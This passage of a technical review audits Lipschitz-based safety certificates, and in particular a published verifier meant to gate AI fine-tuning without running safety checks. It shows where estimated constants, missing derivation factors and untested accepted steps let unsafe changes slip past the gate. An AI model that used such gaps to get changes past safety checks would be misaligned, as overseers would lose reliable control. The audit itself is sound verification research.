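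Structural methods assume more about the plant and need less data. If engineers know that a noise-free plant is linear with three state variables, transitions from three linearly independent states determine its matrix, and the Lipschitz constant L is that matrix's spectral norm. If they know that a higher starting state always leads to a higher later state, two extreme runs bound every run that starts between them, and they don't need L.

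Samari and colleagues describe Lipschitz guarantees for plants without randomness as deterministic. This is true only if the assumed bound on L is correct.

### How a data-driven barrier certificate works

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state, never negative, that is low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, use one for systems with random disturbances. It has to meet three further conditions:

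- B(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- B(x) ≥ λ at every unsafe state;
- from every state x, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x) + c.

The barrier function B starts at 1 or less and rises by at most c per step on average. The system can become unsafe within H steps only if B reaches λ, which has probability at most (1 + cH)/λ. One example covers three five-minute steps in three connected rooms, which start at 17–18 °C and are unsafe at 29–30 °C. With c = 0.627 and λ = 14.87, the probability of becoming unsafe is at most 19.4%, so the rooms are certified to stay safe with probability at least 80%.

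To find B, they choose a polynomial with ten unknown coefficients and draw 6 million random states. They run the system from each state 400 times and average the results to approximate the expected value in the third condition. An optimiser then solves the scenario program by picking the coefficients, λ and c so that every condition holds at every sampled state with the largest possible margin. For the rooms, the margin was 0.46.

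The scenario theorem says that, with high confidence, the solution meets the conditions on all but a fraction ε of the region, here about 4.4 millionths. Any ball of radius 0.263 °C around a state contains more of the region than that. So every state lies within 0.263 °C of one that meets the conditions, and the conditions can worsen by at most 0.263 L in between. The certificate holds if

0.263 L ≤ 0.46.

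This is the m/L argument again, with a required bound of 1.75. Salamati and colleagues used L = 1.5 and accepted the certificate.

The method needs a lot of data. The room example uses 2.4 billion transitions, which would take about 23,000 years to record one after another in real rooms. Salamati and colleagues generated their transitions from equations that they treated as unknown. Samari and colleagues consider both scenario and Lipschitz methods mainly suited to simulators.

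### What the stated confidence covers

Salamati and colleagues state a confidence of 1 − 3β − βₛ, which is 99% for the rooms. β is the chance that the random states leave too much of a region uncovered, and it is subtracted three times because the conditions apply in three regions. βₛ is the chance that the averages over the noise are misleading.

The proof bounds βₛ with an inequality that applies to one state at a time, although the program has 6 million states. This probably does no harm in the room example, where the allowance for error is 14 standard deviations of an average, but the theorem as printed doesn't establish that.

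Neither term accounts for an error in the Lipschitz constant L. The theorem assumes that an upper bound on L is known. The paper later proposes, in a remark, estimating L from data with Wood and Zhang's extreme-value fit, and all three of its examples use such estimates.

If the true Lipschitz constant L for the rooms were 1.8 instead of 1.5, the conditions could worsen by 0.473 between states. This is more than the margin of 0.46, so the theorem would no longer support the certificate. The reported confidence would still be 99%, because L doesn't appear in its formula. If the fitted constant had a known 5% chance of being too low, one could subtract that and claim at least 94% confidence, but the fit doesn't provide that probability.

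The published numbers allow a partial check of these estimates. As the theorem is written, L must bound the slope of every condition, including the one that B is never negative. That condition is as steep as B, which is a known polynomial.

| Example | L used | Required bound | Steepest slope of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms | 1.5 | 1.75 | 4.7 |
| Lane keeping | 10 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
| Heater controller | 12 | 20 | at least 1,200 |

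The estimated Lipschitz constant was high enough in the lane-keeping example but too low in the room example for the theorem as written. The room certificate can be repaired because only its condition on the expected next value involves the plant. An issuer can use L for that condition alone and check the others exactly from the polynomial. According to the equations behind the data, the slope for the expected-value condition stays below 1.

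The same repair doesn't work for the heater controller. B is at most 1 at 23 °C and at least 4,817 at 27 °C, so its slope is at least 1,200 per degree somewhere between them. Opening the heater valve fully raises the next temperature by at least 0.3 °C, which can change the expected value of B by about 360. The condition on the expected value therefore also has a slope far above 20.

This doesn't show that the heater is dangerous, since Salamati and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs and all of them stayed safe. For starting temperatures drawn in the same way, those runs alone support a failure probability below 0.07% with 99.9% confidence, while the certificate's upper bound is 20%.

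An issuer can avoid estimating L by assuming limits on the plant. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, did this for a single heated room. They assumed that the temperature is at most 30, that the next temperature is at most twice the present one, and that the plant's slope is at most 1. They also capped the size of B's coefficients at 12, because L depends on B and they needed L before the program had found B. Their formula gives

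L ≤ 2 × 30 × 12 × (2 × 1 + 1) = 2,160.

The program then needed 1,018,779 sampled states. Much of this bound is slack, because the cap has to allow for the polynomial's constant term of 11.9, which doesn't affect its slope. The extra samples were manageable with one state variable, but with three the number of samples grows as the cube of L.

Later work has not solved this problem. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) correctly calls its sampled value a lower bound on the plant's Lipschitz constant, yet its algorithm offers that value as the simple way to obtain the L it needs. The alternative is to derive L from the controller's Lipschitz constant, if that can be computed. The paper states a confidence of (1 − θ)^q, where q is the number of state-space segments and each segment's bound holds with confidence 1 − θ. Sampling more states reduces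 the spacing between them but can't turn a lower bound on L into an upper bound.

### Estimated constants where the equations are known

Certificate issuers sometimes estimate constants they could have bounded. In *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026) study electric railways in which several substations feed one overhead line and must resynchronize after a short circuit. They know the equations of motion, x′ = f(x), and train a neural network V as a Lyapunov function, so V's rate of change, ∇V·f, must be negative throughout the region.

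They check this on a mesh of size τ. The test at each mesh point is

∇V·f < −L_V(1 + L_f)τ.

L_f and L_V should bound the slopes of f and V throughout the region. But L_f is computed at a single state, the equilibrium, and L_V is the largest gradient found at the mesh points, so neither is an upper bound for the region.

Exact values of L_V and L_f would not be enough either, because by the product rule the slope of ∇V·f can be as large as L_V·L_f + H·F, where H bounds the curvature of V and F bounds the size of f. Liu and colleagues don't derive their formula, which has L_V in place of H·F.

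A one-dimensional example shows that V can pass the check and still rise along a trajectory, even when the Lipschitz constants are exact. Let f(x) = −x and let V have slope 0.5 + 0.6 sin(100x) for x between 0.5 and 1.5, so that L_V is 1.1 and L_f is 1. If the mesh points are at the peaks of the sine, τ is about 0.031. V's rate of change along the trajectory at each mesh point is −1.1x, well below the threshold of −0.07, so V passes. But halfway between mesh points the slope of V is −0.1, so V rises there as x decreases.

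Liu and colleagues' theorem is still valid because it assumes that L_V(1 + L_f) bounds the slope of ∇V·f, but they have not shown that their networks satisfy this assumption. The test also can't succeed near the equilibrium, where the rate of change approaches zero, so a full certificate needs a separate argument there.

With four substations, the method reportedly took 295 seconds, against 3,664 for one that uses a solver to search the whole region. With five, it took 2,361 seconds, while the solver had found no answer after more than 13 hours. The method is faster partly because it leaves out work that a proof would need. The system also recovered from all six emulated short-circuit scenarios, but these tests cover only individual trajectories.

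Proving a Lipschitz constant looks possible here. The equations consist of sines and cosines with known coefficients, which limit the slope of f at every state. V is built from a tanh network with known weights, so its gradient and curvature can also be bounded. The proven constant would probably be larger and require a finer mesh, which could offset much of the saving.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

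Bayesian optimisation uses few trials to search for the best input to an unknown function, such as the controller settings that make a robot perform best. In the safe version, no trial may score below a threshold, because a bad trial could break the robot. A verifier has to check each new setting before anyone tries it.

The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process to the trials so far. This statistical model gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every input. SafeOpt treats μ − βσ as a lower bound on the function at inputs it already considers safe. It then accepts a new input at distance d from a safe one if the lower bound at the safe input, minus Ld, is above the threshold.

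The guarantee depends on β as well as L. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two inputs are related. Each kernel has a norm, called the RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel implies. In the standard theorems, β is the norm of the unknown function plus a term for measurement noise, so the user needs an upper bound on that norm. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a paper on robots, also assumes a bounded norm in its safety theorem.

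A bound on the norm can imply a bound on L. For the common squared exponential kernel with length scale ℓ, a function whose norm is at most 10 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10/ℓ, so a user who guesses the norm is also guessing a limit on the slope.

In practice, users often leave out the norm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, often a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10, for which the theorem requires a β above 10. On average, the true function went outside the supposed bounds in 27% of the datasets. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs evaluated an unsafe input.

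L was calculated from the function's slope on a fine grid and then increased by 10%, so an underestimated L is unlikely to explain these failures. The failure rate applies to one artificial function and one value of β. Other tasks may have lower rates, but a user who must avoid any failure can't safely test whether theirs does.

Using the correct formula for β doesn't help if the norm bound in it is wrong. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that an invalid norm bound leads to significant safety violations, and that there is currently no known way to derive a valid one from what engineers typically know about a system.

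Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety doesn't depend on the norm. It requires a bound E on the measurement noise and a bound on L. If a trial gives a measurement y, the true value is at least y − E, so an input at distance d from that trial is safe if y − E − Ld is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0, a measurement of 2.3, E = 0.3 and L = 5, every input less than 0.4 away is safe. A badly chosen kernel can still make the search less efficient, but it doesn't affect this safety test.

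The user must know the Lipschitz constant L before the search starts. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating it during the search, because measuring slopes requires running trials, and those trials must already be safe. The steepest slopes may also lie below the safety threshold, where the algorithm is not allowed to run trials.

Other researchers keep the norm and estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this and lets the norm differ between regions, so the search can be less conservative where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) goes further by overestimating the norm with a scenario argument and proving that the whole algorithm is safe with a stated probability.

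Methods that estimate a bound on the unknown function's norm are better than a guess because their assumptions are explicit. But finite samples alone can't bound a function's norm, just as they can't bound its Lipschitz constant. The unknown function is also fixed, so any probability attached to the bound must come from something else that is drawn at random. The guarantee then needs an assumption that connects the real function to those random draws, and the trials alone can't establish it.

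### Bounds from physical knowledge

LoSBO is an improvement only if L is known. Fiedler and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that a Lipschitz bound has a practical meaning, as a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Engineers may be able to judge such a limit even when they can't write down the equations.

In the single heated room, for example, heat flows from warm to cold, so two identical rooms that start 1 °C apart with the same heater setting can't be more than 1 °C apart five minutes later. The plant's slope is therefore at most 1, which is one of the limits that Salamati and colleagues assumed for it. Their published barrier is nowhere steeper than 3.1 between 17 and 30 °C. As long as the temperature stays in that range, the condition on the expected next value has a slope of at most 3.1 × 1 + 3.1 = 6.2. This bound is far below 2,160 and requires no equations or sampled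 slopes.

A Lipschitz bound based on the physics of the plant comes with a reason why steeper slopes can't occur, whereas a sampled maximum is only the steepest slope observed. People who know the plant can examine that reason and object to it. The bound is still not proven from a model, so a certificate that uses it is conditional on the physical claim being true.

The reason for assuming a Lipschitz bound may not cover everything the plant does. Suppose the room has a cut-out that switches the heater off at 25 °C. A room at 24.99 °C gets full heat and one at 25.01 °C gets none, so after five minutes they are about 0.5 °C apart. The slope is then 26, and it grows without limit as the two starting temperatures approach the switching point from opposite sides. Contact has a similar effect on robots, because a foot that just touches the ground can lead to a very different motion from one that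 just misses it.

Another problem is that engineers usually know how much a quantity can change per second, while a certificate needs the maximum change per unit of state or parameter. A motor's maximum acceleration limits how far a robot arm can move in a second, but not how much the arm's path changes when someone raises a controller setting by 0.1. Deriving the second limit from the first requires further knowledge of the dynamics, such as the two slope bounds in Gronwall's inequality. This weakens the defence of LoSBO, because its L usually describes how performance depends on controller settings.

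Measurements can show that a physical bound is too low. If two rooms that start 1 °C apart end up 1.2 °C apart, and noise can't account for the difference, the bound of 1 is wrong. But measurements would miss the cut-out at 25 °C unless they included two starting temperatures close together, one on each side of it.

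## A worked audit of one published verifier

In March 2026, Scrivens released two preprints about the parameter-ball verifier that accepts a change if it stays within m/L of a checked system. One presents the theory, and the other, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, reports most of the experiments. Scrivens calls the verifier's zero false accepts "unconditional" for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, citing analytical constants, and "conditional" for language models, where the constants are estimates. The preprints contain enough formulas and numbers to check both labels.

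The main test system is a simulated robot, a single point with mass, that has four seconds to move towards a target without entering any of three circular obstacles. Its controller is a liquid time-constant network, a small recurrent network whose hidden units x follow

x′ = −x/τ + tanh(W_in·o + W_rec·x + b).

Here o is the observation, and τ holds one time constant per unit. The force on the robot is u = W_out·tanh(x). The parameters are the entries of b, τ and the three matrices, so a network with 12 hidden units has 240 parameters.

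To build the verifier, Scrivens searches 5,000 random controllers for the one with the largest margin, meaning the one that stays furthest from the obstacles across a fixed list of scenarios. Checking a new parameter vector against the ball takes about 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the scenarios takes 410 milliseconds.

A single ball leaves little room to improve the controller, so Scrivens chains several balls together. An optimiser improves the controller inside the ball and a full simulation checks the best result, which becomes the centre of a new ball with its own margin and constant. The printed algorithm estimates this constant from samples and multiplies the estimate by 2.5, whatever the size of the network.

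### Two constants for the same controllers

Scrivens gives both proven and estimated Lipschitz constants for seven controllers of increasing size. The estimates come from 200 random changes and 20 changes to single parameters, and they probably include the safety factor of 2.5.

| Parameters | Margin | Estimated L | Analytical L | Ratio | Radius from estimate | Radius from analytical L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
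| 84 | 0.481 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 7 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 11.16 | 141.1 | 13 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 |
| 768 | 0.477 | 9.32 | 560.3 | 60 | 0.0511 | 0.00085 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 203 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 |
| 5,760 | 0.381 | 7.19 | 2,223 | 309 | 0.0529 | 0.00017 |
| 9,984 | 0.340 | 6.04 | 4,221 | 699 | 0.0562 | 0.00008 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 769 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

The analytical constant grows 122-fold, while the estimated one shows no upward trend. The analytical method may get looser as networks grow. The estimate may also fall further below the true constant, since random probes capture a smaller share of the steepest slope in higher dimensions. The table doesn't show how much each effect contributes to the widening gap.

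The choice of constant changes what Scrivens can claim about the verifier's usefulness. The empirical preprint reports that the size of the random changes the verifier can accept scales as d^−0.54, where d is the number of parameters. This is close to the d^−0.5 expected if the radius stayed the same. But Scrivens calculated these sizes by dividing the estimated radius by √d. Repeating the fit with the analytical radii gives an exponent of about −1.5. At 17,408 parameters, a random change of the size Scrivens lists is about 770 times as long as the analytical radius, so a verifier using that radius would almost never accept one.

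The experiments with 240 parameters also used estimated Lipschitz constants. In the main run, where the verifier accepted all 500 changes, L was 44.57, which is 2.5 times the steepest sampled slope. In another run, a gradient-guided optimiser moved the controller by 0.0383, which Scrivens gives as 95% of the radius. Scrivens prints two sensitivity-based constants for this size. Even with the lower one, 112, such a radius would need a margin of 4.5, but the margins printed for these controllers are all below 0.5.

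Scrivens also estimates a separate constant for each group of parameters. If only the time constants change, the safe radius for the 240-parameter controller rises to 0.987, or 37 times the radius for the whole network. But the controller's equation divides by the time constant τ, so the slope has no finite bound in a ball where a time constant can reach zero. The larger radius can be valid only if every time constant is above 0.987 or the code keeps them away from zero, and Scrivens states neither condition.

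### The derivations behind "unconditional"

Scrivens prints two analytical bounds. The first, which Scrivens attributes to Gronwall's inequality, covers a run of length T:

‖u(θ + Δθ) − u(θ)‖ ≤ ‖W_out‖ · exp(‖W_rec‖·T) · T · ‖Δθ‖.

This limits the change in the controller's output u, but the verifier needs a limit on how far the robot's path shifts, including the feedback through later observations. The formula omits the robot's physics and W_in, the matrix through which observations enter the network.

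This feedback can greatly amplify the effect of a small change in a controller's parameter. Suppose the controller outputs θ times the position it observes, and the position changes at a rate equal to that output. If the observed position is held at 1, raising θ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. In the closed loop, a system that starts at position 1 is at exp(θt) at time t. At θ = 1 and t = 4, the derivative of the position with respect to θ is 4·exp(4), or about 218, so the same change in θ moves the system by more than 2.

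The formula doesn't always bound the output either. If W_out is zero, the right-hand side is zero for every Δθ, but a change to W_out itself can produce a force. Deriving the bound again with fixed observations suggests the cause. The formula is then correct for changes to the bias b, but it omits factors needed for the other parameters. The effect of a change to W_in also depends on the size of the observation, the effect of a change to W_rec depends on the size of x, and the effect of a change to τ depends on x/τ².

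For one 240-parameter controller, the formula gave 3,227, which Scrivens describes as 378 times too conservative. That slack might make up for the missing factors, but nobody has shown that it does.

The second bound, which supplies the analytical column in the table, uses a sensitivity equation. Let S_j be the derivative of the system's state with respect to parameter j. With a missing derivative sign restored, the equation is

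S_j′ = A(t)·S_j + e_j(t),

where A(t) describes how the state's rate of change depends on the state, and e_j(t) how it depends on the parameter. Solving it along a trajectory gives the exact slope for the controller that produced that trajectory.

Scrivens calls this bound "trajectory-specific", so A and e_j presumably come from the checked controller's own trajectories. Other controllers in the ball follow different trajectories and have different values of A and e_j. The printed derivation therefore supports a bound only at the centre of the ball, and neither preprint extends it to the rest.

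The analytical radii may still be safe. A random probe typically picks up at least about 1/√d of the steepest slope. If the probes were small, multiplying the steepest sampled slope by √d therefore gives a rough ceiling on the slope at the centre. For the largest controller, this ceiling is about 450 if the estimate includes the factor of 2.5. The certificate could then fail only if the slope rose from 450 to above 6,533 within a distance of 0.00003. For the smallest controller, the slope would have to rise from 28 to above 53.6 within 0.009.

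Such rises look unlikely, especially for the largest controller. But this argument relies on sampled slopes, so it can't justify the word "unconditional". One repair would be to prove bounds on the slope at the centre and on the second derivatives throughout the ball. A second would be to solve the sensitivity equation with intervals that cover every controller in the ball.

The third group of constants is harder to defend. Scrivens also tests four feedforward controllers with 130 to 4,610 parameters and gives all four the same trajectory constant, 45.7. A bound derived from the weights would almost certainly differ between them.

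Scrivens doesn't derive 45.7, but it seems to follow from the robot's physics. The robot has a mass of 1 and damping of 0.5, and the simulation takes 200 steps of 0.02 seconds. If each step updates the velocity before the position, a constant extra force of 1 moves the robot by 4.57. The force can range from −5 to 5, so two controllers can differ by at most 10, and 10 times 4.57 is 45.7.

If this is where 45.7 comes from, it is the farthest two paths can separate along one axis, but L has to be a distance per unit of parameter change. Doubling the output layer's weights makes the force twice as sensitive to changes in earlier layers, at least below the force limit, but would leave 45.7 unchanged.

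For two of the four controllers, the estimated constants are 60.0 and 63.7, both above the supposed bound. If these estimates include the safety factor of 2.5, the steepest sampled slopes were about 24 and 25, which is consistent with the bound. If they don't include it, the steepest sampled slopes exceed the bound, so the bound is false.

### The transformer formula

For language models, the theory preprint offers a formula that would in principle replace the estimates. It concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of fine-tuning a model by freezing its weight matrices and adding to some of them the product of two small trainable matrices. The formula for layer k is

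L_k = (‖γ‖/√ε) · (‖W_v‖/√h) · √(2n).

Here γ and ε are settings of layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a nearly fixed length. W_v is the attention layer's value matrix, h is the size of one attention head, and n is the number of adapted matrices per layer.

The derivation in the appendix contains three more factors: the norm of the key matrix, the squared length of the normalised token, and the larger of the norms of the two trainable matrices. All three disappear from the final formula without any argument that their product is at most 1.

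Omitting the squared token length makes the constant much smaller. Scrivens lists a constant of 94.0 for a model the size of Qwen-7B. The short formula gives the same number to within rounding if γ is 1, ε is 0.00001 and n is 2, so Scrivens apparently calculated it without the missing factors. A normalised token in this model has 3,584 entries and a squared length of about 3,584. Restoring this factor alone would raise the constant to about 337,000. The other two factors could raise or lower the result.

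Scrivens calls the bound "non-vacuous" because about 2.3 training steps fit inside the resulting ball. Restoring the token length but not the other two factors would leave room for less than a thousandth of a step.

The proposition's formula for the whole model also omits a product. A change in one layer passes through every later layer, so the derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the constants of the layers after it, but the proposition only adds up the layer constants. In a 28-layer model where each later layer could double a change, the missing product for the first layer would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

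The language-model experiments didn't use this formula, so its errors don't affect their results. The errors do weaken Scrivens's argument that the theory has already established a bound that now only has to be computed. A finite bound probably exists for a limited ball of parameters, because layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens. But a correct bound might give a radius too small to use.

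### GPT-2 and the capped radius

The theory preprint tests the verifier on GPT-2 with 147,456 trainable parameters. It counts the model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays below 32.6. After fine-tuning, the perplexity was 16.3, which left a margin of 16.31. Scrivens probed 100 random directions, multiplied the steepest slope by 5, and got an estimated Lipschitz constant of 0.168.

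Dividing the margin of 16.31 by this estimate gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at half the length of the parameter vector, or 2.53. The smaller radius requires the Lipschitz constant to be at most 16.31/2.53, or 6.45, which is 38 times the estimate and 192 times the steepest sampled slope.

The cap matters more than the stated safety factor. A linear function of this dimension would need a factor of about 142, which is far above the stated 5 but below the effective 192. But perplexity is not linear, because it is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the same increase in loss raises perplexity more when the loss is already high.

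The results suggest that the Lipschitz bound is loose in the tested directions, although Scrivens also claims they show it is tight. Scrivens's evidence is that the smallest margin among 50 random changes inside the ball was 16.26, almost the full 16.31. But a margin that large means that perplexity rose by at most 0.05, whereas the estimated constant allows a rise of 0.43 at the edge of the ball and the required bound allows 16.31. If the bound were tight, some changes would raise perplexity by nearly as much as it allows.

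### Qwen2.5-7B and the untested steps

The largest experiment fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training 1,261,568 additional parameters. The safety check, which Scrivens calls the oracle, consists of 10 adversarial prompts. Scrivens estimates a constant for each layer, and these constants add up to 90.59. Dividing a margin of 1.0 by this sum gives a radius of 0.0110.

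A training step that stays inside the ball passes without a safety check. When a step leaves the ball, the oracle tests the new model, and if the model passes, it becomes the centre of the next ball. In the empirical preprint, 158 of the 200 steps stayed inside. The oracle tested the other 42 and rejected none.

These numbers imply that the oracle tested only the steps that the verifier hadn't accepted. It seems to have tested none of the 158 accepted steps, except perhaps the last one in a final check. The reported "zero detected safety violations" is therefore almost no evidence about the safety of the accepted steps.

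Scrivens also emphasises that the model moved a total of 2.58, or 234 times the radius of a single ball. Movement inside the 42 balls of radius 0.0110, which the Lipschitz bound covers, can account for at most 0.46 of this. The rest, more than 80% of the distance, must have come from the 42 steps that left a ball, which the oracle checked. Those steps must have averaged at least 4.5 times the radius.

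A more basic problem is that Scrivens doesn't define the margin for this experiment. It is probably the share of prompts that the model handles safely. A second run with 50 prompts ended at 0.98, which is 49 out of 50.

A share of 10 prompts can take only 11 values, so as the parameters change, it either stays the same or jumps by at least 0.1. Its local Lipschitz constant is 0 if the ball contains no jump, and no finite constant exists if the ball contains one, so 90.59 is not the share's constant. If 90.59 instead describes something smoother, such as the model's numerical outputs, it has different units from the margin, and dividing the margin by it doesn't give a safe radius.

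The margin of 1.0 also looks far too large. Scrivens classed the model that scored 0.98 as unsafe, so a model that scores 1.0 under the same rule is at most 0.02 from failing.

A continuous score could avoid these problems. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, its answers stay the same as long as the winning token remains ahead at every position. An issuer could take the smallest lead across the checked answers as the margin. A proven bound on how fast the leads can shrink would then give a valid radius for those prompts.

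In the 50-prompt run, 151 steps stayed inside the ball. The oracle tested the other 49, rejected 20 of them, and the run ended with an unsafe model. Scrivens nevertheless concludes that the guarantee doesn't depend on which oracle is used. If the oracle is consistent, there are two possible explanations for the unsafe ending. The final model may have been inside the ball around a model that had passed, which would make it a false accept and refute the guarantee for that ball. Or training may have continued from weights that the oracle had rejected, which would mean that the procedure didn't enforce the oracle's decisions.

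### False accepts on a small controller

The strongest evidence against labelling guarantees by network size comes from a controller with only 496 parameters. It moves a simulated two-joint arm in Reacher, a standard task in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Scrivens added two circular zones for the arm to avoid, then ran 10 chained balls with 40 checks each. One of five random seeds had 6 false accepts in 400 checks.

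The printed summary gives a mean of 1.4 false accepts per seed, or 7 in total across five seeds. The standard deviation of 2.6 fits 6 false accepts on one seed and 1 on another, so the verifier probably failed on two of the five seeds.

The printed chaining algorithm uses estimated constants, and Scrivens describes the constants for the other MuJoCo tests as 2.5 times the steepest sampled slope, so this run probably used estimates too. If so, the failures are consistent with the theorem and mean that the true constant was more than 2.5 times the steepest sampled slope in at least one ball. Scrivens had also tested safety factors from 1 to 4 without finding an unsafe controller inside the ball, and recommended a factor above 2.

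The seed that Scrivens prints as representative had no false accepts, but even it seems to include a constant that is too low. The third ball has a margin of 0.041 and a radius of 0.058. If the run followed the printed algorithm, the steepest slope sampled there was 0.041/(2.5 × 0.058), or about 0.28. The fourth ball has a margin of 0.029 and a radius of 0.192, so its required bound is only 0.15.

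The third ball's centre lies well inside the fourth ball, because the two centres are less than 0.058 apart. Unless the probe that found the slope of 0.28 extended more than 0.13 from the third centre, it measured a slope inside the fourth ball that was nearly twice the required bound. An issuer who chains balls can check for this without new simulations by comparing each new constant with the slopes already measured inside the new ball.

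The runs in which the verifier accepted or rejected changes all seem to have used estimated constants:

| Experiment | Parameters | Source of the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Point-mass robot, one ball | 240 | 2.5 times the steepest sampled slope |
| Point-mass robot, chained balls | 240 | 2.5 times a new estimate at each centre |
| Reacher, Swimmer and HalfCheetah in MuJoCo | 496 to 1,824 | 2.5 times the steepest sampled slope |
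| GPT-2 | 147,456 | 5 times the steepest sampled slope, with a capped radius |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,261,568 | Estimates with a safety factor of 5, added across layers |

The label should therefore depend on how the constant was obtained, not on the size of the network. These runs support conditional guarantees at most, and the Qwen run supports one only if its margin and constant measure the same quantity. The analytical constants for the seven point-mass controllers could support an unconditional guarantee, but only with a proof that covers the closed loop and every controller in the ball.

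### Replies and missing code

Readers could answer several of these questions from Scrivens's code, such as whether the estimates include the safety factor, how the 45.7 arose, and what the Qwen margin measures. The preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, lists 17 scripts for reproducing the experiments, but its deposit on Zenodo, a public research archive, contains only a PDF. This deposit is the first version, dated 26 March 2026, and no revision or technical reply seems to have followed.

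Floyd, in *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, repeats Scrivens's conclusion that safety gates should use verification, but doesn't examine the constants. Floyd does propose a useful test of whether a verifier produces evidence that a third party can inspect and reproduce on another machine. For this verifier, such evidence would have to include the checked weights, the list of scenarios and the program that computed L.

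## Weighing a conditional guarantee

Scrivens reports zero false accepts for the language models, provided the estimated constants are high enough. Anyone acting on such a report needs to know how far to rely on that result when the condition may be false.

### From doubt about the constant to a chance of failure

If L is at most m/r, the ball contains no unsafe change. A false accept is therefore possible only if L is greater than m/r, so it can't be more probable than that:

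P(false accept) ≤ P(L > m/r).

If the issuer is 95% confident that the true constant is at most the required bound, the right-hand side is 5%. The reported zero then becomes a chance of at most 5% that the verifier ever accepts an unsafe change.

L is a fixed number, so this probability is a degree of belief. A 95% confidence level, by contrast, means that the method gives a high enough value in 95% of the cases it is used on. An issuer can adopt 95% as a degree of belief only if there is no reason to think the present case is harder than the others.

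The 5% is an upper bound, and the actual chance that a change is unsafe depends on how changes are chosen. In the toy case with an estimate of 3 and a radius of 0.67, unsafe changes make up 14% of the ball. Suppose an issuer thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is like this one and a 95% chance that the whole ball is safe. A change drawn uniformly at random from the ball is then unsafe with probability 0.7%. An optimiser that maximises x will choose a change from the unsafe part if there is one, which raises the probability to 5%.

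### Doubt about the argument itself

The inequality applies to proven bounds too, because a proof can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophic risks. They point out that a risk report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

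P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The chance of a flawed argument and a disaster together is then one in a million, so the reader's probability of disaster is about a thousand times the report's. A smaller figure in the report would barely change the reader's probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a particle collider.

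Ord and colleagues argue that when the reported risk is close to zero, a flaw is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than reported rather than lower, because almost any other value is higher.

For a proven Lipschitz bound, the first term is zero. The second is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance that the true constant exceeds the required bound, given the flaw. The latter chance may be small if the bound is loose. For example, if the true constant is half the proven bound, a mistake that lowers the bound by 20% does no harm. But some mistakes, like the one in the false LipSDP theorem, have no limit on how far they can lower the bound.

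It is hard to say how common flaws are. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical retractions, which suggests that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received the scrutiny that top journals' papers do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. They also examine a safety argument of about 30 steps for an earlier collider. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. That collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. These examples make a figure like one in a billion hard to believe, though they don't give an error rate for proofs about neural networks.

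They divide possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculations. For a Lipschitz bound, these are the theorem, the match between the function in the theorem and the deployed system, and the code that computes the number. Each has failed in published work, as Pauli and colleagues showed for a theorem, Murray for a model, and Tobler and colleagues for code. If an issuer is 99.9% sure of the theorem, 99% sure of the model and 99.5% sure of the code, the chance that all three are right is 98.4%, so the probability of failure is at most 1.6% rather than the proven zero.

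An independent second bound, from a different theorem and different code, would make the 0.6% doubt about theorem and code negligible, because both arguments would have to fail. The 1% doubt about the model would remain, since both bounds describe the same function.

These doubts matter less for an estimated constant. If there is already a 5% chance that the estimate is too low, adding another 1% or 2% changes little.

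### The worst case consistent with a stated belief

Reliability engineers met the same problem in the early 1990s when licensing Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The shutdown software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Nobody had said how confident the regulator needed to be in the new figure, or what to do about the remaining doubt.

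Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who will state only one belief: with confidence 1 − x, the probability of failure per demand is at most y. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

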